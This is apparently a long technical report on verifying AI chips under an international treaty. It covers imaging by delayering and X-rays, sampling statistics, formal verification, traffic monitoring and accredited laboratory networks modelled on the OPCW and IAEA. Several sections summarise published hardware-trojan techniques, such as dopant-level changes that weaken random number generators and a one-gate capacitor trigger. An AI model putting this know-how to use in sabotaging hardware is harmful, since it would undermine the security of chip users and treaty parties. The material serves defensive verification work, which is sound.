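An H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, about 850 times the area the Bochum team examined on its 28-nanometre chip. At the same pace, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image the lowest layer alone. The H100's transistors are also much smaller. If the laboratory had to halve the width of each pixel to see them clearly, it would need four times as many pixels, and the scan would take about 14 years.

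False alarms would increase too. If a large AI chip has a billion cells, software with the error rate for the 28-nanometre chip would wrongly flag about 245,000 of them. The laboratory could image a second chip and keep only the flags that appear in the same place on both. If the errors fell at random, about 60 would remain. This should remove false alarms caused by dust, but not mistakes that the software makes on every copy of a particular cell. It would also discard a real change made to only some chips, because the second chip probably wouldn't have it. To avoid this, the laboratory would have to clean the flagged spots on the first chip and image them again before removing the layer.

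The laboratory also has to image the wiring layers above the transistors, although the upper ones are coarser and need fewer pixels. Features in the transistor layer are still shrinking. *3D atomic-scale metrology of strain relaxation and roughness in Gate-All-Around transistors* describes prototypes of the next type of transistor, in which the silicon channel that carries the current is 5 nanometres thick. Inspectors only have to recognise the type of each standard cell, which is much larger than the channel, so they don't need to see every atom of the channel.

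An AI chip's package also contains more than one die. A stack of high-bandwidth memory typically has eight or more memory dies on top of a control die, so the H100's five stacks add about 45 dies to the one that does the arithmetic. Memory dies are highly repetitive, which makes irregularities easier to spot. The control dies contain logic and handle data on its way in and out of memory, so they would be a good place to hide something that an inspection limited to the main die would miss.

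### Scanning faster by using more chips and microscopes

Baker and colleagues recognise that this could be too slow to catch a violation in time, and suggest three ways to divide the work:

- Laboratories could take a separate chip for each layer, grind each one down to its assigned layer, and image them all at the same time.
- They could scan the same layer of several chips at once, since they need more than one image of it to remove noise.
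- They could divide up each layer, either by using microscopes with many electron beams or by slicing the chip into pieces. As a sign of what may be possible, Baker and colleagues mention machines with 260,000 beams, although these write patterns onto masks rather than take pictures.

They expect all this to be expensive because it takes more chips and more equipment, and the equipment must be more advanced, but they don't estimate the cost. Roughly, inspectors who wanted to image 100 layers of an H100-sized die within 30 days would need about 42 microscopes per layer, or 4,200 in total, at the Bochum team's pace for 28 nanometres. If each microscope had 60 beams and worked 60 times as fast, 70 would be enough. The coarser upper layers would reduce this number, and the smaller transistors would increase it. At $30,000 each, the 100 chips would cost about $3 million, probably much less than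 the microscopes.

Using a separate chip for each layer assumes that all the chips are identical. The result is a composite, with the first layer from one chip and the second from another. If one of the 100 chips had an extra circuit spread over several layers, the composite would show only the part in that chip's assigned layer.

They also suggest scanning only certain components, such as a known security module. If the module covered one square millimetre, a layer would take about 37 hours at the Bochum pace, and 100 microscopes working on 100 chips could finish it in less than two days. This makes sense when a treaty requires a particular mechanism and inspectors want to check whether it was built as declared. It would not detect a circuit elsewhere on the die that bypasses the module.

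### X-ray images

X-rays pass through silicon and metal, so a laboratory can look inside a chip without removing its layers. Mynavi News' *JFEテクノリサーチ、空間分解能0.40μmの3次元X線顕微鏡による非破壊解析サービスを開始* (2026) reports that in August the Japanese firm JFE Techno-Research began offering this commercially for chip packages. The firm imaged a processor about 40 millimetres square, still mounted on its board, and could see wiring up to 2 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide where the dies are joined. It says its method makes analysis 10 to 100 times more efficient than cutting a sample open and examining it with an electron microscope.

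Inspectors could use a scanner like this to look for an extra die or memory stack without cutting a chip open. Its best resolution is 0.40 micrometres, which is about 100 times coarser than the finest X-ray images of chips and far too coarse to show the circuit. Even some of the wiring between dies can be too fine for it to show. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) includes a 0.7-micrometre scan of Nvidia's P100, an older AI chip. The scan does not resolve the thin wiring layers in the interposer, the slab of silicon that connects the dies.

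The finest images come from a technique called ptychography, which works without a lens. The laboratory moves a sample through an X-ray beam in tiny steps, so that each illuminated spot overlaps the next. A detector records the pattern of scattered X-rays at each spot, and a computer reconstructs the structure from all these patterns. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

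In 2024, researchers led by the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland imaged part of a commercial chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres, using X-rays from a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator. They had to use a beam of ions to cut out a sample less than 5 micrometres across. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that collecting the data took 40 hours, which an upgrade of the synchrotron could in theory reduce to one.

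An H100's die has room for about 41 million such samples. Imaging them one after another would take about 190,000 years at 40 hours each, or 4,700 years at one hour each. Several of the same researchers concede in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) that X-ray methods are too slow for large-scale chip inspection. They plan to speed up imaging by taking advantage of chips' flat layers. This would also reduce the radiation dose, which can damage the sample.

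Only the X-ray measurement in ptychography is non-destructive, because cutting out the sample ruins the chip. The sample remains available for further tests, as the trade magazine Electronic Device Failure Analysis pointed out in 2021, so a second laboratory could examine the same piece of circuit. Delayering, by contrast, leaves only images of the layers it has removed.

Electronic Device Failure Analysis also describes how the researchers bought an Intel processor in a shop, cut a sample from a random region and imaged it at 14.6 nanometres. They could follow the wiring down to individual transistors without having the design. The magazine reports that they had already laid the declared layout of an older chip, whose design they knew, over a two-dimensional X-ray image. X-rays could therefore help both to extract circuits and to compare layouts, at least over small areas.

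A variant called laminography doesn't require cutting out a sample. It rotates the chip around a tilted axis, so the beam never has to pass through the flat silicon edge-on. *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming*, from the Paul Scherrer Institute, describes mounting a full chip from the 16-nanometre generation. The researchers first scanned an area of 300 by 300 micrometres for an overview, then imaged a circle 40 micrometres wide at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres, which was sharp enough to show the connections in every layer.

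They still had to polish the silicon to a thickness of 20 micrometres to let enough X-rays through. A chip removed from its package and ground this thin is unlikely to go back into a data centre. *LamNI* (Holler, Odstrčil and colleagues, 2020) reports that the instrument can cover 12 by 12 millimetres by stitching scans together. That is less than a fifth of the area of an H100's die. The whole die has the same area as about 650,000 of the 40-micrometre circles.

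The tilted axis also leaves gaps in the data, which make it harder to tell the layers apart. In *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023), a detailed image of a 16-nanometre chip required 2,000 scans with 200 beam positions each, and the boundaries between layers were still ambiguous.

Laboratories without a synchrotron are further behind but improving quickly. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes imaging a chip from the 130-nanometre generation, which is more than two decades old. Imaging about 1,200 cubic micrometres took just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours using the previous detector. The analysis suggests that less than two hours might have been enough.

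For now, X-rays seem more useful for examining a suspicious spot than for searching a whole die. If inspectors using a microscope found the same suspicious group of cells on two chips, they could cut that spot out of a third chip and X-ray all its layers together.

Flashbots mentions short-wave infrared imaging combined with scan chains as a possible alternative that leaves the chip intact. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a camera can capture the larger blocks of a circuit from the back of the chip. Scan chains are built-in test circuits that connect a chip's storage elements in long rows, so testers could count the elements in a block and judge whether the number fits its size. Flashbots calls both this method and X-rays "somewhat promising". Infrared images are too blurred to show individual cells in a modern chip, so a small addition to a large block would probably go unnoticed.

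### Imaging a different part of each chip

Inspectors who can't image a whole die could image a small part of each of many chips. Suppose every chip in a lot has the same small extra circuit, and the laboratory images a different random 5 percent of each sampled chip's area. Each chip then has a 95 percent chance of not showing the circuit. For n chips, the chance that none shows it is

0.95^n

Images of at least 59 chips are needed for a 95 percent chance of covering the circuit at least once, wherever it is on the die.

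The calculation assumes that the laboratory recognises the circuit in every image that includes it. If it recognises the circuit only half the time, and its failures are random, inspectors need 119 chips. They need fewer if the change is spread across the die. If there are extra cells at ten widely separated places on the die, imaging a random 5 percent of it would capture at least one of them about 40 percent of the time, and six chips would be enough.

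Imaging random areas is inefficient because they overlap. The 59 chips would cost almost $1.8 million, and their images would add up to nearly three complete dies. If the inspectors instead divided the die into 20 equal parts and imaged a different part on each chip, 20 chips would cover everything. That would still waste hardware, since imaging one chip completely takes the same microscope time and destroys $30,000 worth of chips instead of $600,000.

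Spreading the work still has advantages. At the Bochum team's pace, fifty-nine laboratories with one microscope each could finish a layer in about nine weeks, while a single microscope would need three and a half years to image one complete die. No laboratory would see more than 5 percent of the design, which might make the owner more willing to agree. The overlaps would also help distinguish dust from real differences in the chips, because the laboratories would image each spot about three times on average, and a speck of dust is unlikely to be in the same place on three chips.

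Inspectors should choose which areas to examine only after the chips have been made, and should exclude no part of the die from the choice. A designer who knew that inspectors always skipped the on-die memory to save time would put the extra circuit there.

Partial imaging is poor at detecting changes made to only some chips, because the laboratory has to pick both an altered chip and the right part of it. If 100 chips in a lot of 10,000 are altered, a randomly drawn chip has a 1 percent chance of being one of them, and imaging a random 5 percent of its area has a 5 percent chance of capturing the altered circuit. The combined chance is 1 in 2,000 per chip, so a sample of 59 chips would reveal the change only about 3 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance, inspectors would need to take apart about 5,900 chips, more than half the lot, at a cost of about $177 million. If they imaged each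 sampled chip completely, they would need only about 295, but at the Bochum pace, imaging a single layer of all 295 would take one microscope three and a half years. The remaining option is to measure the chips intact and take apart only the unusual ones.

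## Why clean results do not prove that nothing is hidden

Every test described so far compares a chip with something else, such as a speed limit, a layout file, a reference chip or an expected answer. A clean result means that the chip matched in the respects the laboratory checked. If the hidden function is already in the specification, a chip that matches the specification will contain the function and still pass.

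Suppose a treaty requires each chip to log its work, and the declared design includes a maintenance command that pauses the log. The silicon matches the layout, the layout matches the netlist, and the chip does everything its documents describe. The command appears in the design text, perhaps under a harmless name among millions of lines. None of these comparisons will flag it, so someone has to read the design and realise that the command could be used to hide work.

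To show that a chip has no forbidden function, inspectors would have to rule out every location, input and physical effect, including effects nobody has thought of yet. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026 draft) quotes a review that found "no accepted method" of proving that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

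### What each test can miss

| Where the hidden function is | Tests it can pass | What could still find it |
|---|---|---|
| In the approved design | Any comparison with the layout or a reference chip | Analysis of the design itself |
| In the doping of a few transistors | Functional tests and images of the wiring | Electron microscope images of the contacts above the transistors |
| In a tiny analogue circuit | Functional tests, power measurements and analysis of the declared design | Images of the whole lowest layer, compared with the layout |
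| In firmware or fuse settings | Comparison of the circuit with the layout | Reading the stored contents with the inspectors' own equipment |
| Added after the inspection | Every earlier test | Seals and new random draws |

Inspectors can look for a hidden function in an approved design by measuring how often each wire in the netlist affects the output. In a circuit that recognises a 128-bit code, changing one input bit affects the output only if the other 127 are right, which happens about once in 2^127 random inputs. Software can flag such wires without knowing the code. It will also flag harmless wires, such as those that handle rare errors, so engineers have to examine each flagged wire. And it would miss the maintenance command if the wires for that command affected the output as often as those for any other.

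Firmware and fuses call for a larger sample, because they can differ from one chip to the next.

### Changes in the doping

Doping, the addition of traces of other elements to silicon, determines whether a region conducts through negative or positive charges. By changing the doping of a few transistors, a foundry can permanently fix their output while leaving all the wiring as declared. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed how much harm this could do.

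"Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans" describes a change to a random number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The unaltered generator produces unpredictable 128-bit numbers. After the change, someone who knew about it would have to guess only 32 bits, or 4.3 billion possibilities, which a computer checking a billion per second could try in about four seconds. To everyone else the numbers still looked random, because the generator encrypts them before output, and they passed the randomness tests of the US standards agency NIST. The altered generator could also pass its built-in self-test, which compares only a short checksum with a stored value.

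In a second design, an encryption circuit, Becker and colleagues made the power consumption reveal the secret key to anyone who knew what to look for. No functional test could find this, because every output was still correct.

Changes like these would matter for a treaty because the keys that sign a chip's log or prove its identity depend on random numbers. A government that could guess the keys could forge the log and the proof of identity. Becker and colleagues also pointed out that a laboratory that can't see doping can't confirm that a reference chip is clean, so most comparisons with one lose their value. They worked with layouts and simulations and didn't have any chips made, but they noted that firms already use a very similar technique to stop competitors from copying their circuits.

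A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, showed that an electron microscope can reveal the doping after all. They polished a test chip down to its contacts, the small metal plugs that connect the transistors to the wiring. The microscope's beam charges the surface, and a contact looks brighter if the region beneath it can quickly supply replacement electrons, which depends on the doping. The four doping combinations they needed to tell apart all looked different under the electron microscope but hardly differed under an optical one.

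The test chip came from the 180-nanometre generation, which is decades old, and the method needs many images. In their conference slides, Sugawara and colleagues estimated that 77 images would cover an encryption circuit of about 15,000 gates. To distinguish all four combinations, the laboratory would need four times the magnification, and so up to 16 times as many images, or about 1,200. An AI chip with 100 billion transistors is equivalent to roughly 25 billion gates. At the same number of images per gate, the laboratory would need about 2 billion images, which would take one microscope 65 years at one image per second.

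Cankaya still describes doping changes as nearly impossible to detect, even with electron microscopy. The 2014 experiment suggests that the obstacle is microscope time, at least on older chips. Inspectors could save most of that time by examining only the circuits where a small change does the most damage, such as the random number generator and the key storage. A foundry that expected this would look for other circuits to alter.

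### One added gate

A doping change can only repurpose an existing circuit, so it is difficult to add an elaborate trigger, and without one, ordinary testing is more likely to expose the change. A digital trigger is harder to find by testing but takes up hundreds of gates, which a laboratory may notice under a microscope. In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) describe this as a trade-off between being caught by inspection and being caught by testing, and look for a way around it.

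Their answer was a capacitor trigger like the one described earlier, and they had a real processor made with it. The trigger needed only one extra gate, placed in an empty spot of the layout. The capacitor filled up only if a wire that ordinary software rarely uses switched many times in quick succession. Otherwise the charge leaked away and the trigger reset. Varied benchmark programs never set it off, but a program written to do so succeeded and gained full control of the processor.

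Analysing the declared design wouldn't reveal the gate, because in this scenario the foundry adds it later. Images of the silicon could, since the Bochum team found every added cell in its experiment. But at the team's false alarm rate for added cells on the 28-nanometre chip, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 12,000 false alarms alongside the one real gate.

*LAT-UP* (Parvin, Goli and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to search for both doping changes and analogue additions without destroying the chip. An infrared laser scans the transistors through the back of the silicon while the supply voltage varies slightly. The reflected light depends on the doping and on whether a transistor is on or off. The laboratory can compare the resulting map with one calculated from the design, so it doesn't need a reference chip.

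In simulations, the altered gates stood out clearly, and so did a capacitor trigger hidden in a small processor. Parvin and colleagues had not yet tested this on a real chip with such a change. Even with a special lens, the laser can resolve only about 200 nanometres, so one spot would cover several transistors of a modern AI chip. Scanning takes hours to days, depending on the area. The laboratory also has to know how much light a normal transistor reflects, and an untrusted foundry could give it false values. Parvin and colleagues suggest scattering reference transistors across the chip to measure this, so the test would have to be planned before production.

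Another option is to build the detector into the chip. Hou, He and colleagues proposed this for processors in *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (2018). But whoever alters the chip can also alter the detector, a general weakness of detection circuits that Becker and colleagues had already pointed out.

### How much a clean result should change the inspectors' minds

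Suppose the inspecting party thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a chip design contains a hidden function, and has a test that finds a hidden function 60 percent of the time when there is one. Out of 100 such designs, ten would contain a hidden function, and the test would find six of them. If the test raises no false alarms, it would pass the 90 clean designs and the four it missed. Four of the 94 designs that pass would therefore contain a hidden function, so a pass lowers the chance from 10 percent to about 4.3 percent.

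For any initial probability q and test sensitivity p, the chance that remains after a clean result is

q(1 − p) / (q(1 − p) + 1 − q)

| Initial chance of a hidden function | After a clean result, sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 95% | Sensitivity 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 4.3% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 29% | 4.8% | 1.0% |

The initial suspicion matters about as much as the quality of the test. A laboratory can estimate p by planting changes and counting how many it finds, but it can't measure q, which comes from intelligence reports, past behaviour and politics. Two governments could therefore accept the same laboratory report and still disagree about whether to trust the chip.

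Repeating the test or enlarging the sample helps only if the test's failures are random. In that case, a second clean result would reduce the 4.3 percent chance to 1.7 percent, and a third would reduce it to 0.7 percent. But if the test missed those four designs because its microscope can't show doping, the chance would still be 4.3 percent after a hundred clean results. A clean result from a different kind of test that could find two of the four would reduce it to 2.2 percent.

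This is a good argument for combining different kinds of evidence. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification for an entire AI agreement, ranging from security features in the chips to network monitors, whistleblowers and intelligence services. If each layer had a 60 percent chance of exposing a violation, and their failures were independent, six clean results would lower the estimated probability of a violation from 10 percent to about 0.05 percent. If one violation in ten were of a kind that no layer could detect, clean results could never lower that probability below about 1.1 percent.

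The 60 percent figure also assumes that the hidden function resembles the ones the laboratory practised on. A designer who knows the test will choose a function it can't detect. If nine in ten cheaters succeeded in this, the test would catch only 6 percent of cheaters, and a clean result would lower the estimated chance of cheating from 10 percent to 9.5 percent. Inspectors should therefore keep some of their methods secret, or choose at random among several after the chips have been made.

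### What a mathematical proof covers

Formal verification uses a proof instead of trying out inputs. Software translates a circuit into logical equations and searches for any sequence of inputs that would break a stated rule. If it proves that none exists, the rule holds for every input, including those no tester would try. A 64-bit adder has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, too many to test, but software can prove from the circuit's structure that every sum will be correct.

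This makes it possible to find triggers that are practically impossible to guess. Suppose the rule is that nothing may change a log entry once the chip has written it, and a secret 128-bit code lets someone break that rule. The code has to be represented somewhere in the circuit, so the software may work it out and report it as a counterexample. But a designer could make finding the code as hard as breaking an encryption scheme. The software would then fail to complete the proof, and the inspectors would at least know they didn't have one.

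A proof covers only the rules that someone thought to write down. For example, a chip that never writes a log entry still obeys a rule that governs only existing entries. Inspectors could add rules that every job must produce an entry and that the entry must be accurate. A rule that the chip must do nothing beyond its intended functions is much harder to write, because it requires a complete description of those functions.

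The proof also covers a description of the chip, not the silicon that inspectors care about. It can help find a backdoor that a dishonest designer put in the design, but it is weak evidence about a real chip unless inspectors also match the silicon to the layout and the layout to the netlist, as Baker and colleagues propose. Even a perfect match at the level of ones and zeros would miss the changes that Becker and Yang studied, which lie below that level.

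Larger circuits are also harder to verify, because the number of possible states doubles with each bit of storage. A proof that is routine for a small block can become impossible for a whole processor. Cankaya argues that only formally verified logic can be secure against every kind of software attack, and that only very minimal devices are simple enough to verify formally. The software that produces the proof could also contain errors or backdoors, though each side can at least use its own tools.

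### Giving the inspectors less to verify

If nobody can prove that an AI chip is clean, negotiators can try to make the agreement depend on less of it.

One approach is to keep triggers from reaching a hidden function, so that nobody has to find it. If a laboratory has run a chip for 30 days without seeing it misbehave, the data centre can cut the chip's power every 29 days. A timer that restarts from zero, such as the 56-bit counter in the earlier example, then never gets further than it did in the laboratory.

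Secret codes need a different defence, which is to scramble data before it enters an untrusted part of the chip and unscramble the result. Memory only has to store data and return it, so a scrambling circuit could add a random number on the way in and subtract it on the way out. For a multiplication unit, the circuit could multiply an input by a random factor and divide the result by that factor. The unit would still do useful work, but a code sent from outside would almost certainly arrive as a different number. If the trigger is a series of commands, the circuit can change their order wherever that does no harm.

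Neither scrambling nor regular restarts work against a function that is always active. A timer survives a power cut if it keeps its count in permanent memory or gets the date from the network. Scrambling needs an honest designer to add the scrambling circuit after everyone else has finished, and in a treaty the designer may be the main suspect. It also needs random numbers that the cheater can't predict, and Becker and colleagues showed how to make such numbers predictable. Regular restarts would be easier to include in a treaty, because inspectors can order them and watch.

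Inspectors could also concentrate on a small part of the chip whose design is public. Baker and colleagues call for highly vetted open-source designs for three security functions, which leading AI chips would then adopt:

- secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved firmware
- Confidential Computing, which protects data while the chip is working on it and can provide evidence of what the chip is running
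- protection against physical tampering

Rival states could each study such a design, prove properties of it, and image only that part of the silicon. This would leave the rest of the chip unverified, including the wires that carry information about the chip's activity to the security module. The approach would also take years to help, because the chips in today's data centres don't contain these designs.

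The nuclear disarmament researchers Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a radiation detector around the 6502, the 1970s processor used in the Apple II home computer. It has only a few thousand transistors, which are large enough to see with an ordinary microscope, and its makers had no reason to sabotage an arms inspection decades later. But it runs at only about a million clock cycles per second, so it could compare two short fingerprints or control a lock in a data centre, but couldn't keep up with the network traffic. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the processor was genuine and check the memory and other parts around it.

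Cankaya proposes a method that does not rely on trusted AI chips. Optical splitters copy all traffic between a group of AI servers and the outside world. A simple device trusted by the inspecting party hashes this traffic and sends out only the hashes, while the inspected party keeps the data. The inspecting party later picks some hashes at random, and the inspected party must feed the matching data into an isolated system inside its own data centre. This system contains a computer trusted by each side. Both computers repeat the AI work that supposedly produced the data, and the system releases a result only if they agree on it.

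Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. The inspected party recomputes the hashes to make sure the monitoring device isn't leaking secrets. It also receives the device's signals and resends them with its own equipment, in case the other side has hidden information in the timing or the light. The inspecting party gets a copy back, so it can check that nobody changed the message.

Both sides need to trust only the parts that contain no logic, mainly the splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures. Checking these parts is far easier than delayering a processor. A basic splitter, for example, is just two glass fibres fused together, which inspectors can examine under a microscope. If a part needs destructive testing, Cankaya would make it easy to swap out, so that inspectors could take it to a laboratory at a moment's notice.

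Under this scheme, a hidden function that changed what a chip sends out would cause a mismatch whenever inspectors sampled the affected data. To stay undetected, a cheater has to succeed every time, but can rehearse in secret on a replica of the system. Cankaya thinks the system should cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent, and be ready within weeks or months.

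It is still a draft, with questions to readers throughout, and much depends on the answers. Cankaya asks how feasible it is to require that everything the servers send out be explainable from the incoming traffic, since a lot of ordinary network traffic has nothing to do with AI work. When a repeated calculation gives a different result, the cause may be cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. Each side also needs processors it trusts, and Cankaya says securing the supply chain for some of the components takes years.

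By default, the monitors cover the link to the outside world but not the much faster links among the AI chips. A group of chips could therefore train a forbidden model without sending it out, and someone could later carry it away on a drive. To prevent this, Cankaya relies on guards, searches, radio and acoustic sensors and, optionally, checks of what the chips have in memory. The monitors also would not reassure a state that had imported its chips and feared a hidden off switch, because a chip with a dormant timer would produce normal traffic until it stopped working.

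## Accredited laboratories and disputed results

A government whose chips fail an inspection will probably dispute the result. It can claim that the laboratory made a mistake, that the laboratory's staff work for a rival state, or that the chip has an innocent defect. Accreditation, the formal recognition that a laboratory is competent to perform a stated test, helps rebut only the first claim.

### What accreditation certifies

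The usual standard for testing laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025. An accreditation body, normally a national one, sends assessors to check that the staff know the method, calibrate their instruments, keep track of samples and understand how far off their measurements could be. Accreditation covers only the tests listed on the certificate, so a laboratory accredited to measure the thickness of a chip's wiring would need separate accreditation to search the chip for hidden functions.

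A search for "anything suspicious" would be hard to accredit because the instruction doesn't define a correct result for an assessor to check against. An assessor can check a more specific task, such as whether a laboratory correctly compares the lowest layer of a die with a layout file and reports every cell that differs.

The standard also requires impartiality, so a laboratory has to identify pressures on its work, including pressure from its owners, and explain how it deals with them. Meeting this requirement doesn't make a laboratory independent of its government. Military laboratories can obtain accreditation, and in arms control they often do.

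### How the OPCW tests its laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors the treaty banning these weapons, relies on a network of national laboratories. Its *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 states as of March, with four temporarily suspended. Most belong to armed forces or defence research bodies. The United States, China and Russia have two each, and Iran has one.

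To become a designated laboratory of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a laboratory needs accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 or an equivalent standard, specifically for analysing chemical warfare agents. It must also have taken part in at least three of the OPCW's last five proficiency tests, in which laboratories analyse samples containing planted chemicals, and have earned three As, or two As and a B, in its latest three. Designated laboratories normally have to take a test every year. If a laboratory fails, the OPCW can suspend it or withdraw its designation, and in either case stops sending it real samples.

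Participants in these tests have 15 days to analyse six samples, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*. A presentation by Atas describes the package as two sets, each with a sample, a control and a "matrix blank", which is the same soil or water without the planted chemicals. By comparing the sample with the blank, the laboratory can tell which substances were already in the soil or water. Staff can't take special care with a blind control, because they don't know which sample it is.

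OPCW (2026) published the results of the latest test in March. A South Korean laboratory prepared the samples, adding seven chemicals for participants to find, and a Spanish laboratory helped with the evaluation. Of the 25 laboratories that took the test for a grade, 12 received an A. These included laboratories from the United States, China, Russia and Iran, which suggests that rival states can agree on which laboratories are competent.

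Ten of the other 13 laboratories reported all seven chemicals but lost marks because they had not supplied enough data to prove it. A Hungarian military laboratory reported all seven and scored zero. Chip laboratories would also need to document their findings thoroughly, since a correct suspicion supported by poor images would count for very little in a dispute.

Participants had two weeks to comment on their marks. Any laboratory that made an error must explain the cause and the remedy before it may take the next test.

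Each test includes only seven chemicals, so a laboratory that finds all 21 in three tests could still have a true miss rate as high as 13 percent (at 95 percent confidence).

### How a laboratory result becomes official

The OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*, a leaflet from around 2014, describes how inspectors split a sample into eight portions. The inspected state keeps one as a reference, the inspectors analyse two on site, and the remaining five are available for laboratories elsewhere. If the OPCW's director-general decides to use outside laboratories, at least two must analyse the sample.

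The laboratories report what is in the sample to the OPCW's secretariat, which includes their results in the inspection report along with any comments from the inspected state. If doubts remain, the director-general asks that state for clarification. If this doesn't resolve them, the matter goes to the Executive Council, a body of member states that decides what to do.

The OPCW tests laboratories on both chemistry and chain of custody, and doesn't reveal which ones worked on a case, according to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. This secrecy protects staff from pressure but doesn't always hold. After the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Britain in 2018, Russia's foreign minister claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different agent, BZ. The OPCW replied that it had put a precursor of BZ into a control sample to check the laboratories' work. To prevent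 such arguments, the organisers of chip tests could deposit a hash of their list of planted changes in advance so that they could later prove which changes were theirs.

The IAEA has a similar network for nuclear inspections because its own laboratory in Austria can't analyze every sample. *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* reports that the laboratory handles nearly all samples of nuclear material, but has capacity for at most 20 percent of environmental samples, such as dust that may contain traces of uranium. Over a decade, the number of environmental samples doubled from about 300 to 600 a year, while the network hardly grew.

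The paper counts 25 laboratories in twelve states plus the European Commission. *Network of Analytical Laboratories*, a page by the Savannah River National Laboratory in the United States, gives a more recent count of 26 laboratories in 14 countries, with seven of the laboratories in the United States. A chip-testing network could easily be even more concentrated, because few countries have laboratories that can delayer an advanced chip.

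The IAEA qualifies each laboratory in its network for particular kinds of work, which can include making test material for the others. Nuclear News' *Savannah River lab qualified to provide safeguards reference materials to IAEA* (2023) reports that Savannah River produces microscopic reference particles for checking the network's measurements. IAEA staff combine the laboratories' results with inspection data and the state's declarations, and report to the agency's Board of Governors, so the laboratory results alone don't count as a verdict on a state.

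### Why Common Criteria certificates are not enough

The nearest model in hardware security is the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating products such as smart cards. The manufacturer writes a document, called a security target, that describes the product's security functions and the threats they should withstand. A licensed laboratory, usually accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, checks the product against this document, and a national body issues the certificate. The Common Criteria has seven standard levels of assurance, and the higher ones require more evidence about the design.

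About 30 states, including the United States but not China, accept one another's security certificates under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. Outside agreed profiles for particular types of product, they generally recognize certificates only up to the second of seven assurance levels. Even friendly governments prefer to rely on their own evaluators when the stakes are high.

The main difference between the evaluation and a search for hidden functions is that evaluators look for weaknesses an outsider could exploit, and generally assume that the manufacturer wants them found. The manufacturer typically pays the laboratory, provides the samples and decides which functions to put in the security target. A dishonest manufacturer would leave the hidden function out of that document. At the higher levels, evaluators study the design and attack the chip physically, so they might find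 the function by chance. But the certificate applies to a type of product, and evaluators don't take random chips from data centres to check whether they match that type.

Accredited laboratories can also miss serious mistakes. In 2017, researchers led by a team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic showed that certified security chips from Infineon had been generating weak encryption keys for years because of an unintentional flaw. An outsider could work out the secret key from the public one.

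A treaty could still borrow the security target for mechanisms it requires. If every chip must contain a secure log, both sides could agree on a document that states exactly what the log has to withstand, and have laboratories test the log against it.

### A network for chips

Each side could choose one laboratory from a list of those that had passed the proficiency tests. Someone would have to run the tests, assign code numbers to the samples and keep the list of planted changes. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed 33 arms control treaties in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* They argue for a neutral secretariat, whose findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated, and propose a new organisation modelled on the OPCW. In their data, though, bilateral treaties use inspectors from the two parties 95 percent of the time, so an agreement between only the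 United States and China might well have no neutral body to do this work.

A chip is harder to split between laboratories than a well-mixed liquid, because its two halves are not interchangeable. If a change affects every chip of a design, each laboratory can test a different chip from the same lot. If it affects only selected chips, the flagged chip may be the only evidence, and the first laboratory to take it apart destroys it for the others. Both laboratories should finish their non-destructive tests before anyone opens the package. They should then delayer the chip together, and each should keep a full copy of the raw images.

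Blind controls could deter a laboratory from protecting its own government. Suppose it receives 300 chips of a domestic design. The secretariat has altered four of them, and the government has altered one other. If the laboratory wants to leave one altered chip out of its report but can't tell who altered which, it has an 80 percent chance of omitting one of the secretariat's chips and being caught.

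This works only if the planted changes look like real ones. The secretariat can load different firmware or have a packaging plant fit different memory, but to test microscope work it would need edited layout files like those in the Bochum experiment. A government that has altered chips could also tell its laboratory exactly what the alteration looks like.

Testing clean controls, which are chips known to comply with the treaty, shows how often a laboratory raises false alarms. A laboratory must test 299 of them without an alarm to establish with 95 percent confidence that its false alarm rate is below 1 percent. If the test is non-destructive, the same chips can then go to the next laboratory.

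If the two laboratories disagree, a third one decides. If each laboratory is wrong 5 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of the three is wrong only 0.7 percent of the time. But if each side's laboratory always supports its own government, the third decides alone, and the error rate is 5 percent again. The parties should therefore choose the third laboratory before any dispute arises, for example by drawing at random from the laboratories that neither side has vetoed.

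### Three false alarms in every sample

Even excellent laboratories will raise alarms about honest chips. Suppose a test wrongly flags 1 percent of compliant chips. In a sample of 295 chips, all compliant, inspectors should expect about three alarms (295 × 0.01 = 2.95). The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99^295 = 95 percent

If a single alarm counted as a violation, almost every honest lot would fail.

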